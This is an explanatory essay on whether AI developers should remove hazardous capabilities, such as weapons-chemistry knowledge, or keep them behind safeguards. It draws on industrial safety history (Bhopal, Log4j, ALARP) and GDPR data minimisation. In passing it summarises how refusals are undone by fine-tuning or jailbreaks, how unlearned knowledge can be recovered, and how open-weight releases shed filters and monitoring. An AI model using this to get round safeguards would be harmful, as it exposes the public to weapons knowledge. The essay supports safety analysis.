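# When mitigations can justify keeping hazards that an AI system never needed

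## What is the difference between removing a hazard and mitigating it?

AI developers can leave a dangerous ability or dataset out of a system, or they can keep it and put safeguards around it. Safety engineers call the first option *elimination* and the second *mitigation*. Mitigation is hardest to justify when the system never needed the ability or dataset, because it is then unclear what anyone gains from the danger that remains.

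Suppose a company trains a general-purpose chatbot for letters, code and homework on text from the web. Some of that text describes in detail how to produce chemical weapons, and the chatbot learns this, though the company never wanted it to and no customer asked for it. The company can now retrain the model without that text, which is slow and expensive, or add safeguards to the existing model.

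The company is invented, but its problem is common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI systems can supply information about developing chemical and biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) also traces the problem at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to training data, because a model that learns from the whole internet learns the weapons material too.

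### Hazard, risk and what remains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adopts two definitions from safety engineering. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the example, the hazard is the assistant's knowledge of weapons chemistry. That knowledge stays the same however many people use the assistant, but the risk depends on how many people use it and falls if the assistant turns away most people who ask.

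AI writers often use the two words interchangeably, as Khlaaf (2023) complained in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. This is harmful here because "We have reduced the risk" can mean either that the chemistry knowledge is gone or that it is still there behind a safeguard.

Eliminating a hazard means taking it out of the design, so that no safeguard against it is needed. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, sorts accidents by probability and reserves the lowest level, "Eliminated", for cases where the hazard is no longer present. The level above it, "Improbable", generally means a probability of less than one in a million. Under the standard, training, warnings and protective equipment can never move an accident from improbable to eliminated, and an improbable catastrophe still counts as a medium risk.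 A safeguard for the assistant that failed once in a million attempts would be excellent, but the assistant's knowledge of chemistry would still be available on the attempt that got through.

Mitigation leaves the hazard in place and makes harm from it less likely or less severe. Some sources also use the word for removing the hazard. The Department of Defense counts elimination as one kind of "mitigation measure". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from an association of leading AI developers, lists the removal of training data among the mitigations. The narrow sense is more useful for describing a choice between removal and mitigation, because the broad sense covers both.

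*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The military standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. That decision often rests on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The company could argue that its assistant is unable to help with weapons, or that it is able but the safeguards prevent it.

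### Where each measure acts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and corrects the weights when the model predicts the text wrongly. After weeks or months, this produces a base model that has absorbed much of what the text contained. In *post-training*, the developer shapes the model's behavior by giving it example answers to imitate and rewarding the responses that people prefer. The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters, and monitors how people use it after release.

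The assistant picked up its chemistry in pretraining. Of the usual measures, only data filtering acts before that.

In data filtering, the developer runs a classifier, a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, over the training data and removes what it flags. Chen and colleagues scored every document this way, removed those above a threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest. If a filter catches everything harmful, the hazard is gone, and the model has nothing to refuse or for an attacker to extract. Real filters miss some harmful text, and this one removed about a third of the model's above-chance score on a test of hazardous knowledge. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a model can sometimes work out harmful information from harmless data. Data filtering therefore aims to eliminate the hazard but may fall well short.

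Most frontier labs use some basic form of training-data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material for a model with downloadable weights, according to company documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). In biology, filtering has been the preferred safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi), and that the makers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

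A worked example in Feakins and colleagues seems to dismiss elimination too hastily, even though they call it the first line of defence. They set it aside for weapons knowledge in one sentence, arguing that the scale of the pretraining data makes it impossible to design the knowledge out completely, and go straight to training the model to behave. But a developer who cannot remove all of the chemistry can still remove much of it.

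Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, usually by further training against it. It is hard to tell whether the hazard is still in the model afterwards, and with most methods it is safest to assume that it is. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes true removal from two weaker results. In one, the model only stops giving the answers under ordinary questioning, and in the other, the knowledge is fainter but partly recoverable. Most methods that adjust the weights step by step achieve only the first of these weaker results. So if an auditor asks about hazardous chemistry and the model doesn't answer, the knowledge may still be there.

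In *RepSelect*, Sondej (2026) found that after unlearning with existing methods, some further training or a handful of examples in the prompt brings the behaviour back. Sondej's own method was much more durable. After an attacker retrained the model, the drop in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with five widely used alternatives. This still doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone. Unlearning can also damage knowledge close to the removed topic. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), researchers generated harmless questions to look for such damage. The altered models gave extremely poor answers to 75.2 per cent of the questions close to the removed topic, although the original model could answer them. Because the researchers were searching for failures, this figure doesn't show how often they occur in everyday use.

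In post-training, the developer teaches the model to refuse when someone asks for help making a weapon, but the whole hazard stays in the model. The Frontier Model Forum, whose own members rely on current safety training, says it changes surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities". Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals, and users can get round them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request or break it into innocent-looking steps.

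Output filtering adds a second model that screens what users type and what the assistant answers, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. The assistant still contains the same chemistry knowledge, but less of it reaches the user.

"Filtering" can refer to data filtering, which determines what a model learns, or output filtering, which determines what people can get out of it. The two are easy to confuse because one tool can do both jobs. For example, the classifier that Chen and colleagues ran over the training data was of a type that Anthropic had developed for screening conversations. A company that says it "filters weapons content" tells a regulator very little unless it specifies which kind of filtering it means.

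A developer can monitor conversations for patterns of misuse, then review them, close an account or call the police. The hazard stays in the model, and the developer may learn of a harmful answer only after the user has it. Monitoring also produces false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, a classifier at Anthropic flagged people who were only discussing the events. A further step cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

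Access limits govern who may use the model and what the model may reach, such as outside networks. A developer might check users' identities or release the model to a small group first. These limits, too, leave the model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry intact. Sometimes they are the reason for keeping hazardous knowledge, since a developer can then offer verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens.

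Output filters, monitoring and access limits depend on people using the model through the developer's own service, and in practice refusals do too. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose weights are public, can run it without the filter or the monitoring and can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, makes this point about methods that suppress what a model has already learned in general. The invented company can therefore use these safeguards only as long as it keeps the weights private and protects them from theft.

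Developers who can use several measures usually do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team filtered the model's pretraining data for harmful content and then added safety-focused post-training. Combining measures makes sense when any single one can fail. In November, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Few people would object to a developer who removes the hazards it can and mitigates the rest, but there is disagreement about mitigating hazards that the developer could have removed.

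### Two questions

Current practice in AI is mostly to ask only whether the residual risk is acceptable, which is a separate question from whether the hazard had to be there.

In the procedure that the Frontier Model Forum describes for its members, developers test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially assist with weapons development. If it has, they apply mitigations and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The procedure never requires anyone to ask why the model has the ability.

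Suppose the company keeps the text on weapons chemistry and adds refusals, an output filter and monitoring. Its analysts put the risk at 1,000 units without these safeguards and 1 unit with them. The difference of 999 is the *mitigation credit*, the reduction in risk that the company attributes to the safeguards in its safety case. A reasonable authority might well accept 1 unit, and the assistant passes the test of residual risk. But the customers want letters, code and homework, which the assistant would do just as well without the weapons text. The assistant therefore fails the test of whether the hazard was necessary, because nobody benefits from the remaining unit of risk.

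The figures are made up, but they show how much the result depends on the estimate. Safeguards that stop 99.9 per cent of the risk leave 1 unit out of 1,000, but if they actually stop only 99 per cent, they leave 10.

A system can also need a hazard but fail to mitigate it adequately. For example, a government laboratory that trains a model to recognise chemical agents in field samples has to include hazardous knowledge of chemistry. If it then lets anyone log in, the residual risk is still unacceptable.

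Someone who defends the industry's procedure could reply that an acceptable risk is acceptable whatever its origin, and that the money for a retraining run might buy more safety elsewhere. This argument has some merit when the risk estimate is solid and removal is expensive. But people generally accept a residual risk in return for something. Feakins and colleagues illustrate residual risk with a nuclear plant, which cannot operate without some chance of a radiological spill. They illustrate risk reduction with protective equipment for workers who handle a chemical that the plant cannot remove. In both cases the operation depends on the hazard, whereas a homework assistant does not need weapons chemistry to do its job.

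The same authors criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment and covering little of the design choices before it. This timing makes a hazard harder to remove, because the company chose the training text months before writing its safety case, and changing it now seems excessive. Asking at the start whether the assistant needed the text would have taken little effort.

Some developers ask whether a model needs the hazard, at least for personal data. Before training the model, the Beam team judged some categories "unnecessary for the training objective" and removed them.

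### What "never needed" can mean

People who say a system never needed something may mean any of three things, and the case for removing it is stronger in some of these senses than in others.

A hazard may be useless for the system's purpose. Instructions for producing a nerve agent don't help anyone write a letter or debug a program, and no legitimate task goes worse without them. Removing them means finding the text and training without it, along with losing any harmless text the filter removes by mistake. But calling something useless requires a stated purpose, and makers of general assistants seldom commit to one. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risk of such models without a defined range of operating conditions. It is at least as hard to say what the models need.

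A hazard may also be useful but replaceable. A paper on synthesizing a toxic compound also teaches ordinary reaction chemistry, and a model that never reads it learns slightly less of that chemistry unless the developer supplies the same lessons from a textbook. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Removing this kind of hazard involves looking for substitutes, and it takes experiments to find out whether good ones exist.

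Finally, a hazardous capability may be useful to only a few users. Toxicologists, weapons inspectors and vaccine researchers have honest reasons to ask questions that a filter would flag. The Frontier Model Forum argues that removing all *dual-use knowledge*, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, would severely degrade models for science, medicine and security. That is a good objection to stripping the knowledge from every model, but a weaker argument for including it in every model, since a developer could give these specialists their own version and leave the knowledge out of the assistant that helps with homework.

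## Why do engineers put removing a hazard before guarding against it?

By default, safety engineers remove hazards where they can and guard only against those that have to stay. The main argument for this approach is accidents in which the guards failed, often several at once. The approach has limits, mostly because of cost, and engineers and regulators still argue about where those limits are.

### The order of precedence

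The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is the military standard that reserves the word "eliminated" for hazards that are no longer present. It also lists five ways of dealing with a hazard, from the most effective to the least. Suppose an armoured vehicle uses a flammable hydraulic fluid to turn its turret:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material. Electric motors could turn the turret, and the vehicle would carry no hydraulic fluid.
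2. If that is not feasible, alter the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe. The designers could pick a fluid that is harder to ignite, or run the pipes well away from the engine.
3. If that is not feasible either, add engineered features or devices, such as an automatic fire extinguisher.
4. If those are not feasible or do not lower the risk enough, add a warning device, such as a leak detector with an alarm.
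5. If the risk is still too high, use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as fire-resistant clothing for the crew. For the two most severe classes of accident, the standard advises against relying on these alone.

On this scale, an AI developer's data filtering is an attempt at the first step, removing the hazard. An output filter corresponds to an engineered feature, monitoring to a warning device, and a usage policy to a posted sign.

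The conditions attached to the list are looser than the ranking suggests. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, a guide for people who buy military equipment, quotes them. The goal is always to eliminate the hazard "if possible". When that cannot be done, engineers should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". Read literally, these constraints limit how far engineers must reduce a risk, but they don't excuse keeping a hazard they could have removed. In practice, programme managers have wide discretion because the standard doesn't define "possible" or "feasible".

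The Department of Defense's standard divides system safety into eight elements. Choosing measures is the fourth and accepting the remaining risk is the seventh, so engineers are supposed to ask whether a hazard can be removed well before anyone decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Elimination has also become more distinct over time. An earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, had four steps and began with "Design for minimum risk", which covered both removing a hazard and reducing it.

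Makers of industrial machinery follow a shorter list, from the standard ISO 12100. Designers first make the machine inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and finally tell users about the dangers that remain. In an older edition, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2003) explained that measures built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards may fail or be defeated, and users may ignore instructions. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps all three kinds of measure. Its first step is broader than the military one because designers can either avoid a hazard or reduce it.

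Workplace safety officers use a third version, the hierarchy of controls, which ranks elimination first, followed by substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls (such as training and shift limits) and protective equipment. Substitution is listed separately from elimination because a replacement usually brings some hazard of its own, as when a painter switches to a less toxic solvent but still breathes it in.

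The three lists differ in how finely they divide the steps, but all put removal first and instructions or protective equipment last. In European data protection law, the question of whether an organisation needs personal data similarly comes before the question of how to safeguard them.

### Bhopal and inherently safer design

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up the idea in a 1977 lecture as "what you don't have can't leak." In 1974, a cloud of cyclohexane had exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killing 28 people. The works held a huge amount of cyclohexane because each pass through the process converted only a small part of it and the rest was sent round again. Kletz thought the industry, which usually responded with more alarms and shut-off valves, was missing the obvious question of why the plant held so much.

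Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design and usually sort it into four strategies. A plant can hold less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process so there are fewer ways to get it wrong. Only replacing the substance, or cutting the amount to zero, eliminates the hazard. The other strategies reduce it, which is why Kletz preferred "safer" to "safe".

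Seven years after the lecture, the Union Carbide pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, became the example that engineers have cited ever since. The factory made an insecticide called carbaryl by reacting methyl isocyanate, or MIC, with another chemical. MIC is extremely toxic, evaporates easily and reacts violently with water. It was an intermediate, which one part of the factory made and another part used up. The site had three MIC tanks that each held up to 50 tonnes, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development (2014).

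On the night of 2 December 1984, about a tonne of water got into a tank that held some 40 tonnes of MIC. The mixture heated, the pressure rose, and toxic vapour escaped through the relief system into the neighbourhoods next to the factory. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000. Nobody knows the true number, partly because nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town beside the plant.

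The factory had safeguards. A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the MIC cold and slow any reaction. The company's own brochure recommended keeping it at about 0°C, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a campaigning account of the disaster. A scrubber, a tower with caustic soda running through it, was meant to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare was meant to burn it. None of the three was in service that night, according to the IChemE entry. Even a working scrubber might not have been enough, since its normal job was to clean routine emissions from the process and from relieving pressure in the tanks, as IChemE describes elsewhere.

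Investigators still disagree about how the water got in, and IChemE counts at least four competing theories. The official Indian explanation is that workers washing out filters more than a hundred metres away let water into a shared vent line, while Union Carbide has long blamed sabotage. The dispute matters for deciding who was responsible and for designing a better valve or lock, but it matters much less to the case for removing the hazard. If the tank had been empty, water entering by any route, including one nobody has thought of, would not have led to a disaster.

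The Indian government's scientific committee concluded that the factory did not need the tank to be full (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas*). It counted the needless storage of large quantities, in very large tanks and for far too long, among the causes of the accident. Kletz agreed that storing MIC was convenient but not essential. A stock let one half of the factory keep running when the other half stopped. The factory could instead have made MIC only as fast as the next step consumed it, with kilograms in the pipes and no storage tanks. Chemists could also make carbaryl without MIC by combining the ingredients in a different order, though this still requires phosgene, another very poisonous gas.

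The factory needed methyl isocyanate (MIC) for the process it had chosen, but it could have chosen another process, and neither process required storing tonnes of MIC in a tank. An inquiry that asked only whether MIC was necessary could have answered yes and overlooked both the other process and the unnecessary storage.

The company had also been warned. *Rethinking Bhopal* describes a safety survey of the sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, whose blueprints the company had used for Bhopal. Union Carbide's managers received the survey on 11 September 1984, less than three months before the leak. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, it explained how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction inside the MIC storage tank.

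The Institute plant went on storing MIC until 2011, despite several accidents. Tyabji (2012), in *Hazard Concerns*, takes this as evidence of how little public safety concerns affected the company's behaviour. After an explosion there killed two workers in 2008, the US Chemical Safety Board asked for an independent study of the alternatives. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), was more cautious than the Indian committee. It accepted that hazardous chemicals are often necessary in manufacturing, and it found trade-offs in each way of using less MIC or none. Replacing the chemistry does involve such trade-offs, but they are a much weaker defence of keeping a large stock, which a plant can shrink without changing what it makes.

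### Log4j

Software can contain unnecessary hazards too. Log4j is a free component that programs written in the language Java use to record what they are doing. Companies and governments worldwide run it, often without knowing, because it is built into other products. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers added a lookup feature, which few users needed, that let a log entry pull in information from other systems. In December 2021 it emerged that outsiders could use the feature to take control of the machines running it, and security agencies gave the flaw the highest possible severity score.

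The first advice was to guard against the hazard. Administrators could turn the lookups off in a setting or add firewall rules to block suspicious traffic, and the maintainers released a version that restricted what the feature could reach. Within days, researchers found that the setting and the new version both left gaps in some configurations, and attackers were rewording their traffic to get past the firewall rules. The maintainers then released another version that removed lookups from log messages entirely and switched off the remaining remote-lookup component by default. People who could not upgrade were told to delete that component from their copy.

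Volkan Yazıcı, one of the maintainers, wrote at the time that the team disliked the feature and had kept it only so that older software would still work. Unneeded hazards often survive this way. Nobody defends them, but someone might be relying on them, and leaving them in does no harm until something goes wrong.

Log4j also shows the limits of removing a hazard late. The maintainers took the feature out of the source code in a few days, but the old version remained in an unknown number of products. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would be around for a decade or longer. If the maintainers had turned down the feature in 2013, those copies would never have contained it.

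### Why guards rank lower

Safeguards decay, and often nobody notices. A broken production pump stops production, so somebody fixes it the same day, but a broken scrubber has no visible effect until it is needed. Only regular testing reveals the fault before then, and people postpone testing.

People also switch safeguards off, usually for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Refrigeration costs money, frequent alarms are maddening, and machine guards slow down workers who are paid by the piece. At Bhopal, managers had shut down the refrigeration months before the leak. A plant that doesn't keep a hazardous chemical doesn't depend on a safeguard that someone might switch off.

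Several safeguards can fail for the same reason. The Bhopal factory was losing money, and the same cuts to staff and maintenance affected its cooling system, scrubber and flare. If each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together only one time in a thousand, but those probabilities can't simply be multiplied when one cause can disable every barrier. AI developers who combine refusals, filters and monitoring also have to worry about shared causes of failure.

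Safeguards low on the list also depend on people doing the right thing, even when they are tired, frightened or badly trained. An alarm, for example, helps only if someone hears it, believes it and knows which valve to close.

Another reason, which engineering standards mention less often, is that removing a hazard doesn't require the designer to foresee the accidents it could cause. A safeguard is designed for a particular accident, so an estimate of how well it works is only as good as the designer's list of accidents. Removal is also easier to check, at least in a factory. An inspector can see that a tank is empty, but the chance that a scrubber will work on some night in the next twenty years is a matter of judgement.

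A removed hazard can return if a new manager orders the chemical again or a programmer puts the old feature back. But someone has to do that deliberately, while a safeguard can lapse because no one maintains it.

### How much removal is worth paying for

A ranking sets the order in which to try the options, but not how much effort to put into them. British law is more explicit about the effort required than the American military standard is. It requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators describe a risk that meets this requirement as ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

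The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine collapse that killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" demands less than "physically possible". The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is in *gross disproportion* to the risk. The test deliberately favours safety, so the employer must still take a precaution when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

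Neither the courts nor the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has fixed how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate. In the 1980s, the regulator suggested to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs of up to three times the benefit could be reasonable for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was high.

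For example, suppose a plant has a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £100 million loss, counting deaths and injuries at their official value. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, or £2 million over a 20-year life if future losses count the same as present ones. Removing the hazard would save the whole £2 million.

| Cost of removal | Cost as a multiple of £2 million | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP with a factor of three |
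|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.5 | Remove | Remove |
| £5 million | 2.5 | Keep | Remove |
| £30 million | 15 | Keep | Keep, with safeguards |

Removal pays for itself at £1 million, and at £30 million its cost is out of proportion by any factor the regulator has suggested. At £5 million, the operator has to remove the hazard if the factor is three but can keep it if the factor is two.

The table compares removal with doing nothing, but in practice operators compare it with a safeguard. Suppose removal costs £1 million, a safeguard costs £200,000, and the operator's safety case assumes the safeguard will stop 90 per cent of the expected loss, leaving £200,000 of it. Removal would then cost £800,000 more than the safeguard and save only that remaining £200,000, a ratio of four to one. The operator can now plausibly refuse removal even in the cheapest row of the table, but only because the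 safety case gives the safeguard that credit.

If the safeguard stopped only half the loss, £1 million would remain, and removal would be worth its cost even on an ordinary cost-benefit test. The break-even point on that test is 60 per cent. With a factor of three, the safeguard would have to stop about 87 per cent of the loss before the operator could justify keeping the hazard. That is just below the 90 per cent in the safety case, and the safeguard would have to maintain that level for twenty years. An operator who counts the safeguard's benefit before considering removal will nearly always find removal too expensive.

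Whether the plant needed the hazard affects the cost in these calculations. Removing something useful means losing what it did or paying for a substitute, which can easily bring the cost to £30 million. If the hazard was never needed, the only cost is the work of taking it out. Because that work costs far more in a finished plant than at the design stage, ALARP makes it easier to justify keeping the hazard if the operator didn't ask early on whether the plant needed it.

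### Hazards that move

Removing a hazard can also fail by moving the danger elsewhere. Early domestic refrigerators used ammonia or sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. From the 1930s, manufacturers replaced these gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither toxic nor flammable and seemed safe until scientists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer.

Oil refineries face this problem today. Many use hydrofluoric acid to make a component of petrol through a process called alkylation. The acid is lethal at 30 parts per million, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), and some refineries have switched to sulphuric acid, ionic liquids or solid catalysts. Sulphuric acid does not drift across a town in a toxic cloud as hydrofluoric acid can. But a refinery uses up far more of it, and trucks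 or trains must bring it in and take the spent acid away, which moves part of the risk from people who live near the refinery to people who live along the route.

The EPA generalizes from such cases to an objection it calls risk shifting, which is that any major redesign can bring unfamiliar processes and hazards that nobody spotted in the analysis. The objection is sound, and it is a good reason to compare whole systems before replacing one chemical with another, but it is much weaker where a hazard had no function. The Log4j maintainers did not have to find another way to do remote lookups for people who had never used them, and an operator who keeps a tank half full does not need a substitute for the chemical that is no longer stored.

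### The American rule on safer alternatives

The United States has spent a decade arguing over whether to require companies to look for safer alternatives. The EPA's Risk Management Program covers about 11,500 sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. In 2017 the agency required paper mills, refineries and chemical plants to analyse safer technologies. It dropped the requirement in 2019 and brought back a stronger one in 2024.

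The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical plants to carry out the analysis. Three kinds of facility must also assess whether the safer options are practicable: refineries that use hydrofluoric acid for alkylation, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. They must then adopt an inherently safer design, a passive measure (one that works without anybody or anything having to act, such as a containment wall), or a combination of other measures that reduces the risk at least as much. So even the stricter requirements do not force a plant to remove a hazard.

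In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cancel all of this for existing processes and keep the analysis only for newly designed and built ones. For those, companies would have to consider inherently safer designs first, then passive measures, then active ones such as automatic shut-offs, and then procedures. The proposal thus keeps the ranking at the design stage, where removing a hazard costs least. For existing plants the agency cites the expense, since modifying or replacing a single hydrofluoric acid unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million.

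The EPA's main argument is a break-even calculation. The safer measures would cost about $169 million a year to implement, and accidents at the affected plants caused about $278 million of damage a year between 2014 and 2023. The measures would therefore have to prevent about 60 per cent of the damage to pay for themselves, or 75 per cent if the cost of the analyses is included, and the agency knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half. It adds that layers of ordinary safeguards may protect people just as well.

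This is an ordinary cost-benefit test that gives no extra weight to safety. With the British factor of three, the measures would have to prevent only about 20 per cent of the damage, or 25 per cent with the analyses. The damage figure also leaves out harms the agency did not price. Ten years of accident records are a poor guide to rare disasters. The EPA argues that 72 per cent of the affected plants had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023, but a plant with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe has a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

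There is also little evidence that compulsory analysis works, and supporters of the 2024 rule should admit that. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates were no lower in places with similar rules. It later decided that New Jersey, one of the main examples, had too few accidents in the relevant industries (zero to two a year) to support a conclusion either way. The new proposal would at least collect some data by asking companies which safer designs they considered for new processes and why they rejected them.

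The two sides disagree on whether accidents are rising or falling. The EPA reports that accidents at sites in the programme's most demanding tier fell by 45 per cent, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. Both can be true, because the first figure counts all reportable accidents in one tier and the second counts only those that hurt someone. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the proposal, counts 113 deaths in more than 2,800 incidents at sites in the programme since 2004.

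The proposal drew about 31,000 comments. In an August note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year. Earthjustice was still describing it as a proposal in late September. Until the EPA finishes the rulemaking, the 2024 rule stands, including its requirement to analyse safer alternatives from May 2027.

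## Can safeguards excuse holding personal data that was not needed?

Under European law, safeguards usually cannot excuse holding personal data that was not needed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to show that they need people's data before safeguards count in their favour. It has no exemption for existing operations like the one the EPA has proposed for chemical plants. However, under the main official guidance on AI, some safeguards can help to show need.

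### Need before safeguards

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR sets out the rule of *data minimisation*. Personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. An online shop needs a home address to deliver a parcel but not to email a receipt.

The rule depends on whether the data is needed, not on how much there is. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) gives an example from France. A pharmaceutical company researching prostate cancer asked to use the medical records of every active patient at the participating centres, most of whom did not have the disease. The French regulator refused, finding that the company did not need data on that scale. Stronger encryption would not have made the records of patients without prostate cancer any more relevant to the research.

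An organisation also needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is rarely practical for text scraped from the web, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned. Private AI developers therefore mostly rely on Article 6(1)(f), known as *legitimate interest*, which has three conditions:

1. **Legitimate interest.** The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot can qualify.
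2. **Necessity.** Using the data has to serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of pursuing it.
3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends on how sensitive the data is, how many people it covers, what they could reasonably expect and what safeguards protect them.

All three conditions must hold, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Suppose a company encrypts its training data, limits access to three employees and answers every complaint within a day. If it could have built the same product without the data, it fails the necessity test, and its safeguards are never weighed in the balancing test.

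Under the GDPR, a developer must compare using personal data with doing without it before claiming credit for protecting it. This order avoids a problem with the British cost calculations for industrial hazards, where an operator can make removing a hazard look too expensive by crediting a safeguard first. Data minimisation applies whatever the legal basis, so a company can't collect data that its purpose doesn't require, even with consent.

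PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a review of enforcement cases in which most organisations relying on legitimate interest failed the balancing test rather than the necessity test. Perhaps most of them did need their data, or perhaps regulators find it easier to criticise a company's safeguards than to prove that it didn't need the data.

### The opinion on AI models

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national authorities, how these rules apply to AI models. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides the national authorities, but they still decide each case on its facts, and courts can disagree with it.

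Paragraphs 70 to 75 deal with necessity. They start from a GDPR recital, or explanatory passage, under which organisations should use personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". For an AI model, regulators should compare the amount of personal data the developer plans to use with less intrusive alternatives that are reasonably available and would serve the purpose "just as effectively". If the developer could pursue the purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary.

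That last point holds however well the developer protects the data. It is also not enough for the data to be useful. The EDPB quotes an adviser to the European Court of Justice who argued, in a case about Meta, that data has to be more than merely "of use" to the company that holds it.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) give more practical advice. They say developers should assess what data they need before they start scraping. Data is easiest to leave out at that stage, just as hazards are easiest to leave out of a factory while it is being designed. Developers should also set precise criteria for what to collect, consider using artificial data instead, and leave out categories they don't need, such as bank transactions or locations, where they can separate them. They should avoid sites that mainly contain sensitive material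 or children's data. The draft does not forbid training on large volumes of personal data, but it warns that narrower collection may be crucial for passing the necessity test. It was open for consultation until 30 October.

### No credit for obeying the law

Safeguards do count in the balancing test. If people's interests seem to outweigh the developer's, paragraph 96 of the opinion allows the developer to add mitigating measures that might tip the balance. But paragraph 97 excludes anything the GDPR already requires, and it specifically mentions data minimisation. Developers can only claim credit for going further, as these examples from the opinion show:

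| What the law already requires | What may count as extra mitigation |
|---|---|
| Leaving out personal data that the purpose does not require | Waiting for a reasonable time before training, so that people can exercise their rights |
| Considering objections based on a person's particular situation | Letting anyone opt out before training, without giving a reason |
| Erasing data on the grounds listed in the GDPR | Erasing data on request even when none of those grounds applies |
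| Publishing the required privacy information | Publishing further details of the datasets, or running a media campaign |

The law requires developers to remove personal data they don't need, so mitigation credit starts from the risk that remains after removal. Suppose an unfiltered scrape carries 1,000 units of privacy risk. Removing the unneeded data lowers this to 300, and an opt-out and an output filter lower it to 200. The developer gets credit for only 100 of the 800 units of reduction, because the other 700 come from doing what the law requires.

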